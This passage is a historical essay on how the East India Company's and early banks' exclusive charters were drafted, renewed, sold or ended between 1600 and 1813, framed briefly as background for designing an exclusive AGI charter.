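# How chartered trading and banking monopolies were renewed or ended, and what this means for an exclusive AGI charter

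## What a charter granted and how its end was written

From 1600 to the early twentieth century, governments in England, the Dutch Republic and the United States gave trading companies and banks exclusive rights, usually for a term of years. As each term ran out, somebody had to decide whether to extend the rights. What decides whether exclusive rights end on schedule matters now because some proposals would give a single body the exclusive right to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Whoever drafts such a grant will have to write an end into it or leave one out, and the drafters of the old charters tried several ways of doing both.

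### The charter and the reasons for it

A charter is a grant by a ruler or legislature that creates a corporation, gives it rights, or both. On 31 December 1600, Elizabeth I granted one to the Earl of Cumberland and 215 knights, aldermen and merchants (calendar of state papers, British History Online). It made them a single legal body, the Governor and Company of Merchants of London trading into the East Indies, later called the East India Company. Among the queen's subjects, only the Company could trade between the Cape of Good Hope and the Straits of Magellan, an area that held much of the world's population (Bogart 2017, *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England*). Later monarchs added powers that now belong to states, letting the Company build forts, keep soldiers, coin money for India and make war or peace with non-Christian rulers, as it reminded the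 House of Commons in an 1813 petition (Hansard, *HC Deb 22 February 1813 vol 24 cc659-76*).

Elizabeth's stated reasons in the *Charter of the East India Company* were the honour of the nation, the wealth of its people, the increase of navigation and the advancement of trade. According to Bogart, England had at least twenty-eight chartered companies in foreign trade between 1555 and 1640, most with a monopoly over one region, and the monarchy favoured the arrangement because it brought in tax revenue, emergency loans and help with governing at home and abroad. Customs duties on the East India Company's trade alone yielded around £30,000 a year by the early 1640s.

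Loans could be far larger than that. The founders of the Bank of England lent the government £1.2 million in 1694 for the war against France. In return they became a corporation with an income of £100,000 a year from excise duties, a yield of about 8 per cent. (The terms appear again in the preamble to Parliament's *Bank of England Act 1708*.)

The third benefit was defence overseas, which was the hardest to value in money. In its 1813 petition the East India Company claimed to have acquired British India at its own expense and risk, "without any charge whatever to the British exchequer". The Company had an interest in saying so. Its petition of the year before, in Hansard's *HC Deb 07 April 1812 vol 22 cc223-32*, said that the wars in India had left it with large debts and sought Parliament's permission to raise more money to pay them. Even so, the government had fought in Asia for decades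 on the Company's credit.

Investors wanted exclusivity for the monopoly profit, which a charter holder earns because the law keeps others out. Governments and companies bargained over this profit. Investors also argued for exclusivity on grounds of cost, since forts and trading posts were expensive and a second English company could bid against the first for the favour of local rulers. The Company's petition gives an example from around 1700, when two English companies briefly competed. Agents of the newer company used their influence with Mughal officials to have the older company's principal officers at Surat imprisoned, which stopped its business there for several seasons. According to the petitioners, the two companies merged because competition would have ruined both.

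Bogart acknowledges an efficiency case for monopoly, based on the violence of the Asian trade and the difficulty of running a company with such poor communications, but concludes that monarchs chose monopoly mainly because it suited their own needs. If that is right, the government's finances should affect renewal at least as much as the merits of the trade.

### The life of the corporation and the life of its privilege

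The exclusive privilege is the part of a charter that forbids others to do what the holder may do. It can end while the corporation continues, and some corporations never had one. The Encyclopaedia Britannica said in 1797 that chartered companies "sometimes have, and sometimes have not, exclusive privileges". This applied to both joint-stock companies, whose members shared profit and loss in proportion to their shares, and regulated companies, whose members paid a fee and then traded at their own risk.

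Some early acts provided for ending the corporation itself, rather than only its privileges. The *Bank of England Act 1696* included a clause that would have ended the Bank as a corporation, so a government that wanted competition in banking would have had to abolish its own banker. In the *Bank Charter Act 1844*, nearly the same clause ended only the "exclusive Privileges of Banking", and the Bank could have stayed in business without them. The East India Company's position changed in a similar way. Under an Act of 1698, repayment of the government's debt would have dissolved the company then being formed. Under the Act of 1793, the Company would survive the loss of its monopoly and could keep trading with India alongside everyone else.

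A monopoly is much easier to end when it is separate from the corporation's legal existence. Shareholders keep a working business, creditors still have a company to collect from, and the government keeps whatever services the corporation performs.

The restrictions on outsiders also depended on the company's business. A trading company's privilege barred all other subjects from a region. A notice in The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, stated that under Acts of George I nobody could go to the East Indies without the Company's licence, and that the Company could arrest offenders there and send them to England to answer for it. Anyone who obtained a foreign ruler's commission to trade there faced a fine. These laws targeted interlopers, traders who entered the Company's market without its permission. Some interlopers carried a rival licence from the king.

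A bank's charter could grant a much narrower privilege. In the 1696 Act, Parliament promised not to allow any other corporation "in the nature of a Bank" to be set up by Act of Parliament while the Bank of England continued. Other bankers still operated in England and issued their own notes, and in 1844 Parliament let existing issuers continue within limits but barred new ones. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 with a similar promise to establish no other bank.

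The East India Company needed ships, agents and courts to defend its monopoly against private traders. The 1696 promise cost almost nothing to enforce because only Parliament could break it, but its value depended entirely on Parliament's willingness to keep it.

### Four ways to write the end

English monarchs at first granted trading monopolies on their own authority. In the 1690s the Commons resolved that every subject had an equal right to trade to the East Indies unless an Act of Parliament prohibited it. From then on, according to *The Government of India*, a digest of the statute law, Parliament decided the Company's privileges. Parliament's inaction, rather than the king's, could therefore extend or end a monopoly, depending on how its terms were drafted.

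| How the charter ends | Example | If the government does nothing | To end it, the government must |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocable on notice | East India Company under the Stuart kings | The privilege continues | Give warning |
| Fixed-date expiry | First Bank of the United States, 1791 | The charter ends on the stated day | Do nothing |
| Notice-and-repayment | Bank of England from 1694 | The privilege continues past the date in the Act | Give notice and repay its debt |
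| No stated end | Federal Reserve Banks since 1927 | The charter continues | Pass a new law |

The charter of 1600 combined two of these forms. It granted the privilege for fifteen years, but Bogart notes that the monarch could void it on two years' notice with little justification. In 1609 James I granted the trade forever, unless he or his heirs judged it unprofitable to the crown or the realm. According to the Company's petition, its perpetual charters required three years' notice. The perpetual grant gave the Company little security, because the king decided whether the trade was profitable and owed the Company only notice if he ended it.

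When a charter expires on a fixed date, the holder has to get it renewed to keep it. In 1791 the US Congress made the First Bank's subscribers a corporation that would "so continue, until the fourth day of March" 1811. The same section gave the corporation its power to own property and to sue, so those powers would end with it on that date. The Bank needed a new law by then to survive, and its opponents only had to block it.

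Under a notice-and-repayment clause, a charter continues until the government acts to end it. The Bank of England's first clause let Parliament end the corporation by giving twelve months' notice at any time after 1 August 1705 and repaying the £1.2 million and any arrears of the annual payment. That date was the earliest Parliament could give notice, not the date the charter expired. If Parliament gave no notice, the Bank continued indefinitely without renewal.

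The amount the government had to repay before it could end the Bank also rose, because new borrowing from the Bank could be added to it. In 1696 Parliament moved the earliest date for notice to 1710 and required the government to repay all the principal and interest on other government debt the Bank held. Under Queen Anne it extended the corporation until the government had redeemed a further issue of Exchequer bills, a form of short-term government borrowing. By 1844 the main debt was £11,015,100, about nine times the original loan, and the earliest date for notice was August 1855.

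*The Legal and Political Foundations of Permanent Capital*, a paper on the East India Company and the Bank, argues that the Company's loan of 1698 was redeemable in theory but not in practice. The figures for 1698 support this, since the loan was £2 million and Bogart puts the government's total tax revenue that year at about £4.6 million. The argument is less convincing for later years, because a government could borrow elsewhere to repay the Company or let a rival supply the money, as a group of merchants offered to do in 1730. By 1811 Parliament had to clear only £1.2 million of remaining debt to end the Company's monopoly, and it voted to do so. The strength of a repayment clause depends on how large the debt is relative to the government's other means of raising money, which can change a good deal over a century.

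A legislature can repeal a charter with no stated end, as it can any other law. But nobody has to review the charter by a set date, so a critic of the holder has to find both the votes and the parliamentary time to reopen the question.

### The clause of 1793

The East India Company's renewal of 1793, which took two years to negotiate, shows how these clauses worked. In the preamble to the *East India Company Act 1793*, Parliament continued the exclusive trade for twenty years from 1 March 1794, "liable to be discontinued at or after the End of such Period" on three years' notice. The operative clause, which the Company recited in its petition of 1812, let Parliament give notice at any time after 1 March 1811. The three years could therefore run within the twenty, and the monopoly could end in the spring of 1814, not 1817 as the preamble alone might suggest.

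The exclusive trade would cease only after Parliament had given notice, three years had passed, and the public had paid the Company whatever the public then owed it under the Acts of that session, "and not before or sooner". If Parliament had done nothing in 1811, the monopoly would have continued through 1814 and beyond, and ending it would still have required three years' notice.

Parliament acted promptly. On 4 April 1811 the Chancellor of the Exchequer moved that the government give notice that it would pay off the remaining debt of £1,207,559 15s., with arrears, on 10 April 1814. In the very brief debate recorded in Hansard (*HC Deb 04 April 1811 vol 19 cc711-2*), Thomas Creevey, a member of the Commons, remarked that William Pitt had given the same notice in 1791 and that the renewal had not followed until 1793. He hoped the House would have as long to think this time. A minister declined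 to promise this, and the House agreed to the motion.

Creevey's remark suggests that members did not regard notice as a decision to end the monopoly. Pitt had given notice and then renewed the monopoly. But after the notice of April 1811, the monopoly would no longer continue by default. It would end on a known day unless Parliament renewed it, so the Company had to ask for renewal. Giving notice was also easier than renewing. The Speaker notified the directors in writing after a Commons vote, and the Bank Charter Act of 1844 expressly made a Commons resolution alone sufficient for notice, whereas renewal needed a full Act. Parliament gave the Company notice again in 1831.

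By 1811 the Company governed much of India, and under the 1793 Act it held its territories and their revenues only for the same term as the exclusive trade. Parliament had also left open whether the territories belonged to the Company or to the public. If notice ran out and Parliament passed no new law, the monopoly would end cleanly, but so would the statutory basis for governing what the Company put at more than fifty million people. Letting both lapse was hardly practical, whatever members thought about the trade. The Company seems to have understood this. In its petition of April 1812, it asked first to keep the government of India and left the settlement of the trade until last.

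## The East India Company's renewals, 1600 to 1793

In 1811 Parliament gave the East India Company the notice that the Act of 1793 required. The governments that granted the Company's earlier charters were seldom as careful. For much of the seventeenth century, they let other traders into its territory while its charter was still in force, without using the notice clauses.

### Rival licences under the Stuarts

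The Company's first directors had close ties to the crown. Its first governor, Thomas Smythe, had negotiated with the Dutch for Elizabeth and supplied her troops in Ireland. Bogart finds these ties unsurprising, since the monarch could void the charter of 1600 on two years' notice.

These connections did not keep rivals out for long. In 1604 James I licensed Sir Edward Michelborne, whose patron was the new Lord Treasurer, to discover and trade with China, Japan, Korea and Cambodia. All four lay inside the Company's limits, and the licence expressly overrode earlier grants. Michelborne took two ships to Asia and returned in 1606, having gained little. In 1607 James gave a second group a grant to find a northern passage to China and the East Indies.

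The Company asked James for a more secure charter and in 1609 got a perpetual one, which he could still end on notice. In 1617, without ending that charter, James, who was also king of Scotland, chartered a Scottish East India Company under the Scottish seal. Its area included the East Indies and the territory of the Levant Company, which held the English monopoly of trade with Turkey. The two English companies bought out the Scottish licence, paying for exclusivity that their own charters had already granted them.

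By the 1620s the Company's trade had proved profitable while the crown's tax revenue was stagnating. In 1620 James demanded £20,000 from the Company for himself and the Duke of Buckingham because of prizes it had captured from the Portuguese. In 1624 he offered to become an investor and send out ships under the royal standard. The Company refused, arguing that nobody could be in partnership with a king and that the crown would end up with the whole business. In 1628 Charles I proposed to take a fifth of the stock and profits in return for royal protection. The Company refused again, although *The Company and the King* dates a low point in its fortunes to that year, after it had abandoned its settlements in Japan and lost its place in the Spice Islands.

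In 1635 Charles licensed a rival syndicate to trade to Goa, Malabar, China and Japan. Its promoters included Endymion Porter, a groom of the king's bedchamber, and William Courteen, a merchant who had lent Charles money. The syndicate, later known as the Courteen Association, credited the king with £10,000 of stock and his secretary of state with £1,000. When the Company protested, Charles replied that Courteen's ships were going on a voyage of discovery, and that the Company had no grounds to complain because it had neglected to make discoveries itself. In 1637 he authorised the partners to trade for another five years. The partners had little success, but according to Bogart they did the Company a great deal of financial damage.

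The Company had no good remedy against any of this. Its privilege came from the king, who also decided what it covered, and by 1635 he held a stake in the firm that was infringing it.

In 1641, short of money because of his conflict with Parliament, Charles I also made the Company hand over its stock of pepper, valued at £63,283, and promised to pay in four instalments. The Company never recovered about half of the money. Bogart regards this "pepper loan" as a precedent, because the Company later lent to successive governments in exchange for promises to respect its monopoly.

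One government's promises to the Company did not bind the next. In 1649, after Charles I's execution, a group of interlopers offered the new Council of State a loan of £4,000 and the Company offered £6,000. The Council recommended that the two merge. The Company lent the Council £50,000 in 1655 and received a new charter from Oliver Cromwell in 1657, but within a year Cromwell's son had licensed an independent trader. When the monarchy returned in 1660, the new regime cancelled the Company's loans to the old one and nullified Cromwell's charter. The Company started again by giving Charles II plate worth about £3,000, giving his brother £1,000 in cash, and making a loan of £10,000.

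Charles II was a more dependable grantor. The Company lent him £270,000 between 1666 and 1678, and he confirmed its privileges in 1676 when the Levant Company, the woollen industry and interlopers attacked it together. Its share price rose from about £80 in 1672 to £365 in 1681. Its profits attracted a new group, which raised £1 million and asked the king to charter a rival, but he refused. The Company gave him 10,000 guineas and promised a similar gift every New Year's Day for the rest of his reign, an arrangement that protected its monopoly only as long as he remained king.

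### The auction of 1698

When the Revolution of 1688 replaced James II with William III, the Company was allied with the losing side. Its dominant figure, Sir Josiah Child, had tied it to the Stuart court and the Tory party. Thomas Papillon, a director who supported the rival Whigs, had quarrelled with Child, sold his shares and left. In 1690 he led a syndicate that raised £180,000 to campaign against the Company in Parliament. The Company also spent heavily, and in 1695 the Commons investigated allegations that it had paid out more than £200,000 to influence the king and members of Parliament.

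Few members wanted to abolish the monopoly at this stage. *The Government of India* describes a Commons majority that favoured a single joint-stock company but wanted to remodel the old one and merge it with its challengers. When Child refused the terms, the House asked William to give the Company its three years' warning. The Company then accidentally forfeited its charter by failing to pay a new tax on joint-stock companies. Child obtained a new charter in October 1693 with the help of lavish bribes, and the Company promptly used it to have a ship, the *Redbridge*, detained in the Thames on suspicion of heading for the East. The Commons responded in January 1694 with its resolution that only an Act of Parliament could close the trade, which meant that both the old company and anyone who wanted to replace it needed Parliament's approval.

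The sale took place four years later, at the end of an expensive war with France. William made it known that he expected a loan. According to Bogart, the old company offered £500,000 at 4 per cent interest. Adam Smith, in Book V of *The Wealth of Nations*, puts the offer at £700,000, nearly all of the company's capital, and *The Government of India* gives the same figure. Parliament instead accepted a rival syndicate's offer of £2 million at 8 per cent, made on condition that the syndicate receive the exclusive trade.

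The government chose the loan with twice the interest rate and three or four times the principal. It would pay the syndicate £160,000 a year, against £20,000 or £28,000 to the old company. Smith explained the choice by the poor state of public credit, which made it more convenient to borrow £2 million at 8 per cent than £700,000 at 4. The government had also paid about 8 per cent to the founders of the Bank of England in 1694. If that was roughly the going rate, the old company, unlike the syndicate, was offering a real discount in return for its monopoly. But the syndicate could produce a very large sum at once, because the promise of exclusive trade persuaded its subscribers to put up the money.

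The size of the loan mattered so much because the government had run large deficits during the war. In Bogart's figures, the deficit was 3.5 per cent of tax revenue in 1692, 47 per cent in 1693 and 66 per cent in 1696. In 1697 the government spent £7.9 million against revenue of £3.3 million, a deficit of 140 per cent. By 1698 it was running a small surplus, so the loan was mostly for paying bills left over from the war. Bogart suggests that with a smaller deficit, the government might have accepted the old company's modest offer and left its privileges intact.

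Evidence from party politics supports the same conclusion. Bogart searched the biographies of every MP of the period for speeches, motions and other recorded actions for or against the Company, and compared these with the MPs' parties. He counted each MP at most once per session on each side, so an MP active in several sessions appears several times.

| Parliaments | Majority party | Members acting for the Company who belonged to the majority | Members acting against it who belonged to the majority |
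|---|---|---|---|
| 1690–95 | Tory | 30 of 51 (59%) | 20 of 84 (24%) |
| 1695–1700 | Whig | 7 of 31 (23%) | 16 of 26 (62%) |
| 1701 | Tory | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

The number of active supporters seems to have mattered less than which party they belonged to. Between 1690 and 1695 the Company survived even though its recorded opponents far outnumbered its supporters. It lost in the session of 1697–98, when its supporters outnumbered its opponents twelve to ten, but only two supporters belonged to the Whig majority, compared with eight opponents. The Whig leader Charles Montagu, who had to raise the money as Chancellor of the Exchequer, argued strongly for the new company.

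It is hard to separate the effects of party and money on the outcome. The Whigs gained control in the same years that the deficit peaked, and the larger bid came from the group with better Whig connections. A Tory ministry facing the 1697 deficit might well have been tempted by £2 million too.

### What the winning bidder got

The new company's rights were weak for the price it paid. The statute of 1698, printed in the Statutes of the Realm as *An Act for raising a Sum not exceeding Two Millions*, gave the subscribers the "whole and sole" trade from 29 September 1698. Parliament could end it on three years' notice given after 29 September 1711, once it had repaid the loan. But the old company could go on trading until 29 September 1701, so the new company had no exclusive right for its first three years.

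The old company put £315,000 into the £2 million loan, becoming a large subscriber to the company that was supposed to replace it. This gave it the right to trade on that sum after 1701. It also obtained a private Act that kept it in existence until the government had repaid the whole loan. It already had the ships, trading posts and experience that the new company lacked. According to *The Government of India*, the new company's privileges were of no real value to it in these circumstances.

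Careless drafting made things worse because, as Smith notes, the Act did not clearly require all the subscribers to join a single joint stock. A few merchants who had subscribed only £7,200 between them insisted on trading separately, and Parliament later allowed them to continue until 1711.

Competition was hurting both companies, and in 1701, after the Tories had regained a slight majority, they agreed to merge. They signed the agreement in 1702 and for seven years traded jointly under twenty-four managers, twelve from each company. In 1709 the old company surrendered its charters and the United Company became the only company. Shortly before the merger was complete, the government, again at war with France, demanded a further £1.2 million without interest. The United Company lent the money in return for confirmation of its monopoly. The annual interest stayed at £160,000 while the debt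 rose to £3.2 million, so the effective rate fell from 8 to 5 per cent.

The old company lost the auction but later regained most of its former position as a partner in a larger monopoly. In about ten years, the government raised £3.2 million from a trade for which the old company had first offered £500,000 or £700,000.

### The price of each renewal

After the merger Parliament extended the monopoly five times before 1800. Bogart and *The Government of India* between them give the terms.

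| Agreement | Existing guarantee ran to | What the Company gave | New guarantee ran to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1709 | 1711 | £1.2 million lent without interest | 1726 |
| 1712 | 1726 | No major payment recorded | 1733 |
| 1730 | 1733 | £200,000, and a cut in interest on the £3.2 million debt from 5% to 4% | 1769 |
| 1744 | 1769 | £1 million lent at 3% | 1780 |
| 1781 | 1780 | £400,000, and three-quarters of profits left after an 8% dividend | 1791 |
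| 1793 | 1791 | Up to £500,000 a year from any surplus, and 3,000 tons of shipping a year for private trade | 1814 |

Some of these dates are the earliest on which Parliament could give the three years' notice required to end the monopoly. Under the Act of 1781, for example, Parliament could give notice only after 1 March 1791, so the trade would stay closed until at least 1794.

The extension of 1712 was a minor event by Bogart's account, but the one of 1730 was seriously contested. Merchants from London, Bristol and Liverpool petitioned the Commons for a new company that would control the trade by selling licences to anyone who wanted to send out a ship, without trading itself. In return, the petitioners offered to pay off the government's entire debt to the East India Company, in five payments totalling £3.2 million between 1730 and 1735, and to charge the government less interest.

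This proposal was more radical than the one of 1698 because it would have opened the trade to any merchant who paid the fee. The Company objected that when Parliament last allowed competition, rival buyers had pushed up prices in India until the goods were not worth buying, and rival sellers had pushed down prices in England until nobody could profit. Smith thought the first complaint implausible because English demand was a tiny share of Indian commerce. He accepted the second but considered it an argument for competition, since low prices were good for everyone except the Company.

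The petition failed by 223 votes to 138. Parliament then extended the Company's monopoly to 1769, the longest extension it received in these agreements. The interest cut saved the government £32,000 a year, and the rival offer of a cheaper loan probably helped persuade the Company to accept it.

Bogart connects the timing of the attack with the Company's political position. In the Parliament of 1722–27, eight or nine of its current or former directors sat in the Commons, and 67 per cent of them were Whigs, compared with 56 per cent of all members. In the next Parliament, between five and eight directors sat in the Commons, and only 28 per cent of them were Whigs, compared with nearly half of all members. The petitioners also had the support of Tories and of dissident Whigs who thought the prime minister, Robert Walpole, was corrupt and too close to the big chartered companies. Afterwards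 the Company moved back towards the government, and by the 1740s 83 per cent of its directors in the Commons were Whigs.

These percentages describe very small groups, since 28 per cent of five to eight people is about two. The Company also won comfortably in 1730, when its connections were weakest. Walpole insisted on the renewal even though the monopoly was unpopular. The Company's connections may explain why rivals thought 1730 was a good time to challenge it, but they do less to explain why the rivals lost.

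In 1744 the government sought more money from the Company, although the existing guarantee still had twenty-five years to run. Britain was fighting its most expensive war to that date, and the Company had to lend £1 million at 3 per cent, which covered just over a tenth of the deficit. In return, the government extended the guarantee by eleven years.

### Security after 1744

Every agreement from 1709 to 1744 was made before the existing guarantee expired, and the next two were made at or after expiry. Bogart bases his main claim about the eighteenth century on this pattern. He argues that after 1744 governments renegotiated the monopoly only when its term expired, whereas before then a need for money or a change of ministry had been enough to reopen a bargain. He interprets the change as a step towards the rule of law, at least for powerful organisations.

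He gives two reasons for it. First, politics became more stable. By the 1750s the Whigs had held a Commons majority for more than thirty-five years, most Tories accepted the ruling dynasty, and the Company no longer had to fear that a new government would punish it for befriending the last one. Second, the government became better at raising money. Tax revenue per head rose by more than 60 per cent between 1690 and 1750. The Treasury also developed the three per cent consol, a perpetual annuity that it could sell to the general public and buy back later. Because it could now borrow reliably from many investors, it had less need to press one company for an emergency loan. The Company had lent to the government in each war up to 1750, but it did not have to in the Seven Years' War of 1756 to 1763.

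The second explanation fits the dates better. By 1744 the Whigs had been dominant for almost thirty years, yet a Whig government still reopened the bargain. The demands for war loans stopped only after public borrowing had improved. But stable politics may have been necessary for that improvement, in which case the two causes are hard to separate.

The claim can be tested on only two renewals after 1744, and it applies only to the exclusive trade. In 1750, with thirty years of the guarantee still to run, Parliament again reduced the interest on the £3.2 million debt, first to 3.5 and then to 3 per cent. Much larger interventions followed after the Company acquired an Indian state.

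### The revenues of Bengal, 1767 to 1773

The Company's forces defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. Smith records a contemporary estimate that the new revenues exceeded £3 million a year. The shareholders raised their dividend from 6 to 10 per cent, and ministers began to question whether a trading company should keep the income of a conquered country.

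In 1767 the government claimed the territories for the crown, and the Company agreed to pay it £400,000 a year to keep them and their revenues for two years. Parliament capped the Company's dividend at 10 per cent. A second agreement in 1769 continued the annual payment for five years and let the dividend rise gradually to 12.5 per cent. The Company would owe the government less if the dividend fell below 10 per cent.

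Both sides were claiming shares of money that the Company did not have. *The Government of India* reports that the Company already had debts of more than £6 million, an army of about 30,000 men, and obligations of about £1 million a year to Indian rulers. Its employees were making fortunes from money that should have gone to the Company. War in southern India ended in defeat in 1769, and a famine the next year killed more than a third of the people of Bengal. The directors kept paying dividends of 12 per cent or more. In July 1772 they admitted that they were £1,293,000 short of what they needed for the next three months.

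By 1773 the Company was in arrears on the £400,000 a year it owed the government and on its customs duties. The government had to rescue it with a loan of £1.4 million, which the Company repaid within about five years. In the same year, partway through the term guaranteed in 1744, Parliament reorganised the government of Bengal and set up a supreme court at Calcutta.

None of this reduced the Company's monopoly, and the Company gained new privileges in the North American tea trade, which led to the Boston Tea Party. So Bogart's claim holds, but the Company's security was narrow. Parliament respected the date on which the exclusive trade could end, but it restricted the Company's dividends, took a share of its revenue and reorganized its government abroad.

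### The renewal of 1781

The guarantee of 1744 was due to run out in 1780, in the middle of the American war. The prime minister, Lord North, needed money and first asked for a £2 million loan in return for renewal. The Company refused, and in 1779 he lowered the request to £1.4 million. When it rejected that too, he threatened to terminate the charter when it expired. Two years later he dropped the loan and settled for a single payment of £400,000 and a share of future profits.

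North had the legal right to carry out his threat, but doing so would have been difficult. France had a strong navy in the region and was trying to take the Indian revenues for itself. The Company was planning the war in Asia with the government and paying for the army there, which the government would otherwise have had to fund itself. Bogart concludes that the government could not seriously challenge the Company at such a moment. This war protected the Company's privilege, whereas in 1698 the need to pay for a war had led the government to put it up for sale.

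The Company also had supporters in the Commons. Bogart, using lists compiled by an earlier historian, finds 57 members representing its interests in 1784 and 69 in 1790, or 10 to 12 per cent of the House. They sat on both sides of the House. When North made his strongest threats, the main opposition group, the Rockingham Whigs, defended the Company.

The Company never paid the whole of the reduced price of £400,000, even though Parliament passed four more Acts between 1782 and 1784 to give it more time. It was also behind with its customs duties throughout the decade.

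### Fox's India Bill

Parliamentary committees had meanwhile produced damaging reports on the Company's rule in India. In 1783 Charles James Fox, who led a coalition government with North, introduced a bill that would have taken control of the Company from its shareholders. Seven commissioners named in the bill would have controlled its territories, revenues and commerce, and could have appointed or dismissed anyone in its service. For four years they could have been removed only at the request of either House of Parliament. Nine assistant directors, chosen by Parliament from the largest shareholders, would have managed the details of trade.

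Fox's bill would have changed who controlled the Company but left its exclusive trade in place. His opponents focused on the appointments, because whoever chose the commissioners would in effect control thousands of profitable posts in India. William Pitt denounced the bill as a device for handing those posts to Fox's supporters. The bill passed the Commons by large majorities, but George III intervened directly to have the Lords reject it. He then dismissed the ministry and made Pitt, aged twenty-four, prime minister.

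Bogart cites the episode as evidence of the Company's political strength, since its directors and shareholders had joined forces with the king. They helped, but the king's intervention was decisive, and he had his own reasons for wanting Fox out. Pitt's Act of 1784 also suggests limits to the Company's power. According to *The Government of India*, it was based on the same principle as Fox's bill. It let a Board of Control appointed by the king direct everything relating to the civil and military government of the Company's territories and their revenues, and the directors had to obey. The Company still had its monopoly and the right to make appointments.

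### The renewal of 1793

By the next renewal, the monopoly faced a new kind of opposition. Its earlier challengers had mostly been merchants who wanted the privilege for themselves or licences to share in it. In 1792, Liverpool merchants and Manchester manufacturers lobbied instead to open the export trade from Britain. The manufacturers wanted to send cotton cloth to India more cheaply, and the merchants wanted the goods to leave from Liverpool rather than London.

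They could also draw on Smith's argument that joint-stock companies trading abroad without an exclusive privilege "have commonly mismanaged the trade", and that those with one "have both mismanaged and confined it". Donoghue's *Adam Smith on the “Wretched Spirit of Monopoly” in the East Indies* describes the Company as the complete embodiment of the mercantile system Smith set out to attack. His argument had little effect on the terms of the 1793 renewal.

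Henry Dundas, who negotiated for the government, was open to free trade in exports but wanted to keep the monopoly on imports. The Company had to get any surplus from the taxes it collected in India to England, and Dundas believed that its own import trade was the best way to do it. He settled on a compromise in which the Company kept the whole monopoly for another twenty years but set aside at least 3,000 tons of shipping a year for private trade.

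This was a small fraction of the total. *War, politics and India* (2012), a chapter on the fight over the monopoly between 1793 and 1813, still considers it an important victory for the outsiders, because Parliament had recognised that they had some rights in the trade. At the time, the Company's supporters saw it as a practical answer to smuggling and a sop to merchants and manufacturers whose demands were incoherent.

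The government again needed the Company's help to hold India. War with France looked increasingly likely during the negotiations and had begun by the time the bill reached Parliament, where it passed without serious opposition.

The Company's members of Parliament gave Pitt another reason for caution. Of the 69 that Bogart counts in 1790, 35 supported Pitt and 25 the opposition. He argues that if the 35 had withdrawn their support over an unfavourable charter, they could have seriously affected Pitt's ability to govern. This may slightly overstate their influence. In 1784, the nearest year for which Bogart has figures for the whole House, Pitt's side led the opposition by 17 percentage points, or about 95 members. If the lead was similar in 1793 and all 35 had joined the opposition, Pitt would still have led by about 25. But a minister would not willingly risk losing that many votes to lower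 Manchester's export costs, especially at the start of a war.

The renewal was supposed to benefit the public through a payment of £500,000 a year to the Exchequer. Under the Act, however, this payment would come only from what was left after the Company had met its necessary expenses, paid interest on its debts, set money aside to reduce them, and paid its shareholders a dividend of up to 10 per cent. According to *The Government of India*, there was never a surplus.

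The terms of payment help explain why earlier governments had done much better. In 1698, 1709 and 1744 the government asked for a loan and had received the money by the time it extended the privilege. In 1767, 1781 and 1793 it accepted promises of future payments, at least partly dependent on profits, from a company whose accounts it did not fully understand. If the profits did not appear, the government could in principle refuse the next renewal, but that might be twenty years away. In the meantime it needed the Company to pay for an army, so the Company kept its monopoly whether or not it made the promised payments.

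According to *War, politics and India*, the Company's leaders felt reasonably secure in the years immediately after 1793, confident that they had largely satisfied the outside merchants and that those merchants would remain amenable.

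## The loss of the India trade in 1813

The Company's confidence lasted about fifteen years, until December 1808, when the minister responsible for India warned the Company's chairmen not to expect the government to support renewing its monopoly on trade with India. In July 1813 Parliament opened that trade to other British merchants.

The Act of 1813 ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India. From 10 April 1814, any British subject with a ship of at least 350 tons could get a licence to trade beyond the Cape of Good Hope, except with China (Kumagai, 2008, *The Lobbying Activities of Provincial Mercantile and Manufacturing Interests against the Renewal*). For another twenty years, the Company kept its monopolies on the China trade and on tea, and continued to govern its Indian territories. The Act asserted the Crown's sovereignty over those territories, a question Parliament had left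 open in 1793. It also required the Company to keep separate political and commercial accounts.

Ministers gave up the India monopoly in stages, agreeing first to open exports and only later to let Indian goods into ports other than London. Several explanations of the monopoly's end in 1813 fit one of these decisions much better than the other.

### The correspondence with Melville

In September 1808 Robert Dundas, the President of the Board of Control, asked the East India Company's directors whether they wanted to raise the question of renewal early. They did, and they asked for another full term and for public help with the Company's debt in India, which had grown from £8 million in 1793 to about £32 million. Dundas, who became Lord Melville in 1811, was the son of the Henry Dundas who negotiated the renewal of 1793. His letters to the Company appear in Black, Parry, and Co.'s *Correspondence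 and Proceedings in the Negociation for a Renewal of the East-India Company's Charter* (1812).

Dundas replied on 28 December that he could not encourage the Company to expect ministers to support any privilege that stopped British merchants from trading with India in their own ships, though he made an exception for China. He described these as preliminary remarks rather than a plan agreed with his colleagues, so the letter does not prove that the cabinet had decided anything. In December 1811, however, he told the Company that there was not "the least expectation" of the government departing from his proposals.

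In January 1809, the directors argued that an open trade would not sell more British goods, because most Indians could afford little beyond rice and light cotton clothing, and richer Indians had few uses for European products. American merchants had traded freely in the region for twenty years and still paid mainly in silver. The directors also pointed out that private merchants had hardly used the shipping space reserved for them in 1793, except to send wine to Europeans in India.

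Low demand for shipping space did not show that there was no demand for the India trade, because the space came with restrictive conditions. According to Kumagai, Glasgow's Chamber of Commerce complained that a merchant had to apply by 30 August for space on a ship leaving the following March or April, and had to pay the freight or give security for it within fifteen days. He also could not post an agent in India without the Company's permission.

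The directors also admitted that the India trade had gradually ceased to be an important source of profit, for the Company or anyone else. They defended the monopoly mainly on political grounds, warning that an influx of Europeans would endanger British rule. But if the trade earned so little, the Company could hardly claim that losing it would be a great sacrifice, and it was unclear why many Europeans would come to India.

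Melville answered the commercial argument in a letter that Bogart quotes. He argued that it was unjust to shut out private merchants if they could trade more cheaply and energetically than the Company. If the Company traded well, he said, its large capital and advantages in buying goods in India would let it beat them without a monopoly.

In March 1812 the directors reluctantly agreed to put a proposal for open trade to their shareholders. Philips (1940), in *The East India Company 1784-1834*, dates the chairmen's private acceptance of open exports to 18 March. The chairmen assumed, with Melville's approval, that imports from India would still come only to London. Philips attributes the concession to the growth of private trade and to pressure from London merchants and the agency houses, firms that traded and managed money for British residents in India. The provincial merchants had not yet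 begun lobbying together in London.

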